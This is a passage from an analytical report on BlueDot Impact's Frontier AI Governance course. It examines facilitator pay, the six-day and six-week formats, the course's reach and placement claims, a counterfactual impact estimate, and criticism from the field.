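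Facilitators on the earlier course earned much less per session. BlueDot Impact paid them £80 for each discussion unit and £60 for each introductory or project session, a total of £1,180 for one group, including paid training. BlueDot put this at £27 to £40 an hour, which implies two to three hours' work in total on each discussion unit. But it also told applicants to expect about five hours' work a week, and £80 for five hours is £16 an hour.

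BlueDot trained those facilitators for two weeks before the course, with two hours of independent study and a two-hour discussion each week. The training covered how to run discussions rather than AI itself. BlueDot's *Facilitator Training* course has the same purpose, and BlueDot has put its session plans online. It is unclear whether governance facilitators now have to take it.

### What "Teaching Fellow" means

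BlueDot introduced Teaching Fellows in 2024 because it thought that people who led several cohorts taught better, gave more useful feedback on the curriculum and did more for participants afterwards. Ordinary facilitators led one or two cohorts. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Teaching Fellow* offered a 16-week contract to lead five to ten, for £4,900 to £9,600 a round. Fellows would also help improve the curriculum. Candidates went through a short application, a 40-minute interview and reference checks. For the round starting in January 2025, *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance* put the workload at 12 to 30 hours a week and added a practice session to the selection process, in which interviewers played the participants.

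The title probably has a looser meaning now, because in a six-day intensive, five cohorts would mean ten hours of discussion a day and ten cohorts would mean twenty. BlueDot's earlier advertisement for its five-day courses, *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety*, had the same problem. It offers £4,940 a week for five cohorts, the same amount that Fellows on the long course earned over 16 weeks. At the stated hourly rate, earning that would take at least 123 hours of work a week, so somebody presumably copied the long course's pay table without changing it.

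No facilitator of the current governance course has been publicly identified. For the earlier course, Luke Drago recruited 20 to 30 facilitators, and BlueDot Impact says they included former senior diplomats and technical leaders from major AI companies. Elise Racine, a former Teaching Fellow with a governance background, is a doctoral candidate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and has advised the UN and US agencies. Her staff profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme, doesn't specify which BlueDot course she taught. These examples suggest that BlueDot can attract experienced people, but they are weak evidence about the typical facilitator because BlueDot and a later employer chose which people to mention.

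### Six days or six weeks

BlueDot says both formats cover the same material. For the governance course's sister course, it recommends the intensive format to people who can "clear a week" and the part-time format to those with other commitments, and says both "end in the same place". There appears to be no published comparison of what participants learn in each format, for the governance course or any other BlueDot course.

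People may be more likely to finish a short course. In the modular proposal, BlueDot argued that a long commitment puts applicants off, that attendance tends to fall over time, and that more weeks mean more chances for something to interfere. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session of BlueDot's alignment course, down from 71% in the previous round, and suggested that an added week might be the cause. The comparison is weak evidence because the drop is small, other things changed between the rounds, and both were long part-time courses.

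Outside research on shortened courses is mildly encouraging. *New Evidence and Next-Generation Questions on Shortened Course Formats*, from the education philanthropy Ascendium, covers studies of US college systems in Virginia and Tennessee. Preliminary findings suggest that students from shortened courses did at least as well in the next course as those who had studied for a full semester. Ascendium also wants more direct tests of what students learn. None of the studies looked at a six-day course, so they are probably weak evidence about BlueDot's intensive.

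The intensive is demanding, at six to seven hours a day, about twice as long as a day on the old Fast-Track run by AI Safety Fundamentals. Strahle's method would need adapting, because a reminder sent two days ahead would arrive before the previous day's session. Someone who fell behind on the intensive would need another group with a free place almost at once, whereas a part-time participant has several days to catch up.

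The larger drawback of the intensive is probably that it leaves less time to think about the disputed questions in Unit 5. Over six weeks, participants can try an argument on colleagues, notice that it fails and come back with a better one, while in six days they may mostly defend their first reaction. But people who discuss related questions every day remember what the others said, and they may get to know each other better. The intensive seems a good choice for someone between jobs who might otherwise never finish. A serving official would probably do better with the part-time version, if they can find six or seven hours a week.

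### Certificates and support afterwards

Participants in official cohorts receive a certificate on completion, which they can share publicly. In May, the governance outline listed the certificate last, after the personal plan. What counts as completion is less clear, including how many discussions someone can miss. For an employer, the certificate is probably a sign of selection and sustained effort, since there is no known exam.

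Graduates can join BlueDot's alumni community, which has a Slack workspace, an opt-in directory and networking events. BlueDot also runs events on governance. In spring 2026, its *AI Governance Club* hosted an online panel on how governance should respond to AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The speakers were a specialist in offensive security and a strategist who works on the proposed AI law in Brazil, a country the syllabus barely covers.

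BlueDot offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 to participants who want to act on their plan by running a project, hosting an event or testing an idea. Career Transition Grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, support people leaving a job to move into the field. Participants apply for these grants separately, and finishing the course does not guarantee either. BlueDot also says the course includes no full-time research placement, so anyone who wants supervised research experience has to find a fellowship elsewhere.

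## How many people it has reached and how it has been received

BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published how many people have applied to, joined or finished Frontier AI Governance, or how many cohorts it has run. The only figure found for this course alone comes from BlueDot's post on who should apply, where it said it was turning away about 75% of applicants. The post is undated, but its place in BlueDot's sitemap suggests it came out between mid-February and late April 2026. At the time, BlueDot treated its AGI Strategy course as a prerequisite. It no longer does, so the current rejection rate could be quite different.

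In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 47% of applicants to the old twelve-week governance course, compared with roughly 25% for the new one a year later. The rate may have fallen because more people applied to the wrong course, rather than because BlueDot raised its standards. BlueDot thought most of the people it rejected were applying to the wrong course.

A typical round in early 2026 may have had dozens of participants, but this is a rough guess based partly on the rejection post. In it, BlueDot complained that dozens of applications every round gave "apply for fellowships" as a plan, so the total number of applications was presumably higher, perhaps a hundred or more. Discussion groups had seven to nine people. At a 25% acceptance rate, 32 applicants would fill one group of eight and 160 would fill five, if everyone accepted took their place.

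Three application deadlines are known, all in 2026: 15 February, 5 April (from the page copy saved by Longterm Wiki) and 15 November (from the BlueDot Impact homepage). The first two are seven weeks apart and the last two are 32 weeks apart, but BlueDot probably ran other rounds between April and November, since it says it launched monthly courses in 2025. A monthly schedule would mean about ten deadlines from February to November. The three known dates can't confirm that, because which deadlines are known depends on when somebody saved a page.

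### Totals for all BlueDot's courses

BlueDot's larger numbers cover everything it teaches, including technical AI safety and biosecurity:

- **2025:** about 5,000 people trained, in a job advertisement from BlueDot Impact
- **January 2026:** over 6,000, in another advertisement, BlueDot Impact's *Community & Operations Generalist*
- **March 2026:** over 6,000 alumni, on the course page
- **April 2026:** over 7,000, in a profile of BlueDot Impact on a jobs site
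- **July 2026:** over 5,000, in an apparently outdated summary of its website by BlueDot Impact
- **November 2026:** over 10,000, on the BlueDot Impact "About us" page
- **December 2026:** both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained, on the AGI Strategy page of BlueDot Impact

The two December figures could both be true, but BlueDot may have updated one and forgotten the other. It is also unclear whether "trained" means finishing a course or only starting one.

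It is unclear which of the yearly figures on the "About us" page are annual counts and which are running totals. BlueDot reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure must be a running total, because it equals the total for BlueDot's whole history. If the earlier figures are annual counts, they add up to 4,800, close to the 5,000 BlueDot claimed in 2025. But when BlueDot merged its websites, it wrote that it had grown to train 3,500 people across 110 countries, which sounds like a running total. In that case, it would have trained about 2,600 people in 2024.

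BlueDot grew quickly in 2026. The recruiter Jack & Jill described a plan to go from 3,000 to more than 10,000 participants a year across all the courses. The governance course's share is unknown, but it is probably less than a quarter, because there are four main courses and most people start with AGI Strategy.

Independent groups that use the curriculum would add to the course's reach. BlueDot Impact (2026) asks organisers to report how many people finished, but there is no public count of these groups or their members.

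### What the job figures mean

In 2025 BlueDot said that around 1,000 of its graduates, about a fifth of everyone it had trained, worked in "high-impact jobs". It planned to place 1,000 people in such roles that year. It did not define a high-impact job, and no public account of whether it met the target has been found. By April 2026 it claimed "hundreds" of graduates at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute alone. These claims describe where alumni work, so they may include people who already worked there when they took a course.

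BlueDot's main claim in 2026 is that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". The claim was already on the homepage on 20 March, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, and it was still there in November, when the stated number of alumni was about two thirds higher. The rate may have held steady, or BlueDot may not have recalculated it. "Graduate" seems to mean someone who completed a course, but BlueDot does not explain what makes a role impactful, whether a fellowship counts, or how it found out what graduates were doing.

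In October 2026, BlueDot Impact introduced a podcast with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, by estimating that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. If 25% of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni were in "impactful roles", that would be 2,500 people, or nearly the entire field. It seems plausible either that "impactful roles" include many jobs outside full-time AI safety work, such as those in biosecurity, or that the 25% applies to a narrower group than all alumni, perhaps those who answered a survey.

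Even a well-defined placement rate would not measure the effect of a course. Suppose 100 people finish a course and 25 of them find impactful roles within six months. If 15 of them would have found such roles anyway, the course raised the placement rate by only 10 percentage points, from 15% to 25%.

Many people who take Frontier AI Governance would probably have succeeded without it, because BlueDot looks for applicants who have already started engaging with the subject and have a specific plan for afterwards. But a six-month placement rate leaves out people who take longer to find a job and those who stay in their current job and make better decisions there.

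BlueDot has tried to estimate the effect of a different course, the alignment course it ran in 2022. It received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Based on the application forms, it thought 18 of those 342 people were already working on AI safety. After searching their online profiles and surveying them in January 2024, it concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full time.

That is an increase of 105 people. Of these, 85 had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claimed only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot believed most of them would not have been in the field without the course, though in its conclusion it credited the course with all 20.

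Of the people offered places, 36% ended up in AI safety, but BlueDot credited the course with bringing in at most 6%, or 20 people. The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £7,500 for each of those 20 people, leaving out the value of its help to 85 others.

This estimate is much more useful than a placement rate, but it still relies on BlueDot's judgement of what people would otherwise have done. Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI anyway over those two years. BlueDot could have compared them with some of the 108 applicants who did not get offers, ideally borderline ones. With a 75% rejection rate, it should now have plenty of borderline governance course applicants for a similar comparison. No such study is known, and Jones acknowledged in the 2024 alignment retrospective that measuring graduates' impact directly is very difficult.

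The evidence for the earlier governance course is weaker. AI Safety Fundamentals told applicants that top projects had put people in touch with policy teams in national governments or had directly influenced policy, but it did not say which policies. Frontier AI Governance has no project phase, so even a well-documented success of this kind would be little evidence of what the newer course achieves.

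### Reviews by participants

No public review by anyone who took Frontier AI Governance has been found. The closest is a comment under the rejection post, apparently from an unsuccessful applicant, who wished all rejections were so informative and planned to apply again. The comment is slight evidence that BlueDot explained its admissions well, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the teaching.

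BlueDot Impact had no participant testimonials on the governance page in November either, although it did quote alumni on the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course. The lack of reviews is weak evidence about quality, because the course has had its current name for less than a year and most people who take a free online course never write about it.

One participant in the AGI Strategy course, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, liked its attention to incentives, coordination failures and weak institutions, and the way it moved from the problem to what people could do about it. Frontier AI Governance has similar aims but different readings and exercises, so this praise may not apply to it.

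### Standing with employers and other courses

BlueDot has a good reputation among AI safety employers. In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations in the field, and its *Survey results* puts BlueDot's courses first among the training programmes that respondents recommended more than once, ahead of several fellowships. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to be hired outside technical research.

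*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) dates the original newsletter to September 2025, so respondents were presumably thinking of BlueDot's older courses. 80,000 Hours did not report how many people recommended each programme. The field is also small, and BlueDot lists 80,000 Hours among the places where its alumni work.

The organisers of the *Canadian AI Policy Course*, which prepares early-career professionals for policy discussions in Canada, consider people who have taken BlueDot's earlier governance course to have the minimum background they need. In August 2025 the earlier curriculum also appeared on the NHS Learning Hub, a training site for health staff, as BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025). It had no user ratings after an update that September. There is no clear evidence of a European or university course based on the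 governance curriculum, though BlueDot's permissive terms make one likely.

All of this is evidence of the earlier course's reputation, some of which the new course may have inherited. It doesn't show that the new course is good, particularly since BlueDot has removed much of the background that an organiser in Canada might expect its graduates to have.

### Criticism of BlueDot as a route into the field

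The most developed criticism came in 2025 from an organiser of local AI safety groups, who complained that funders and experienced colleagues kept responding to proposals for new courses by asking "why not just send people to BlueDot?" The organiser admired BlueDot but thought this attitude discouraged useful work. BlueDot was rejecting promising people, and anyone who missed a deadline for the twelve-week governance course might wait months for another. Local groups could also offer contacts and careers advice that an international course could not.

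BlueDot's chief executive agreed with much of this, called BlueDot a tiny team doing something very specific, and said a rival would push it to improve. Another staff member admitted meeting rejected applicants who seemed exciting. Often they were just bad at written applications, and some got in on their third or fourth attempt. Shorter, more frequent courses should have reduced the wait since then. The problem with written applications may have got worse, because BlueDot now rejects more people and treats the application as a sign of how someone will behave in a discussion.

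One person objected to the organiser's argument on the grounds that AI safety is not a local problem, so there is no reason to teach it locally. They made an exception for governance, which seems right because laws and institutions differ between countries and BlueDot's examples are mostly American. Someone who hopes to work in Ottawa would probably benefit from taking the Canadian course as well as BlueDot's, and BlueDot has little to lose if they do.

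Employers may also want things that no short course can provide. In early 2026, BlueDot Impact published *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on interviews with hiring managers who struggled to find people able to lead work independently. These managers wanted a strong track record, from either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. The new governance course has no project phase, so participants have less chance to start building that record.

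A related complaint applies to AI safety training in general, much of which comes from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Critics argue that people who rely too heavily on the movement's resources are at a disadvantage when they apply for jobs elsewhere, because they compete with candidates who have much wider experience. This is probably a bigger problem for new graduates than for the lawyers, economists and diplomats BlueDot also wants to attract, who already have that experience and mainly need to learn about AI.
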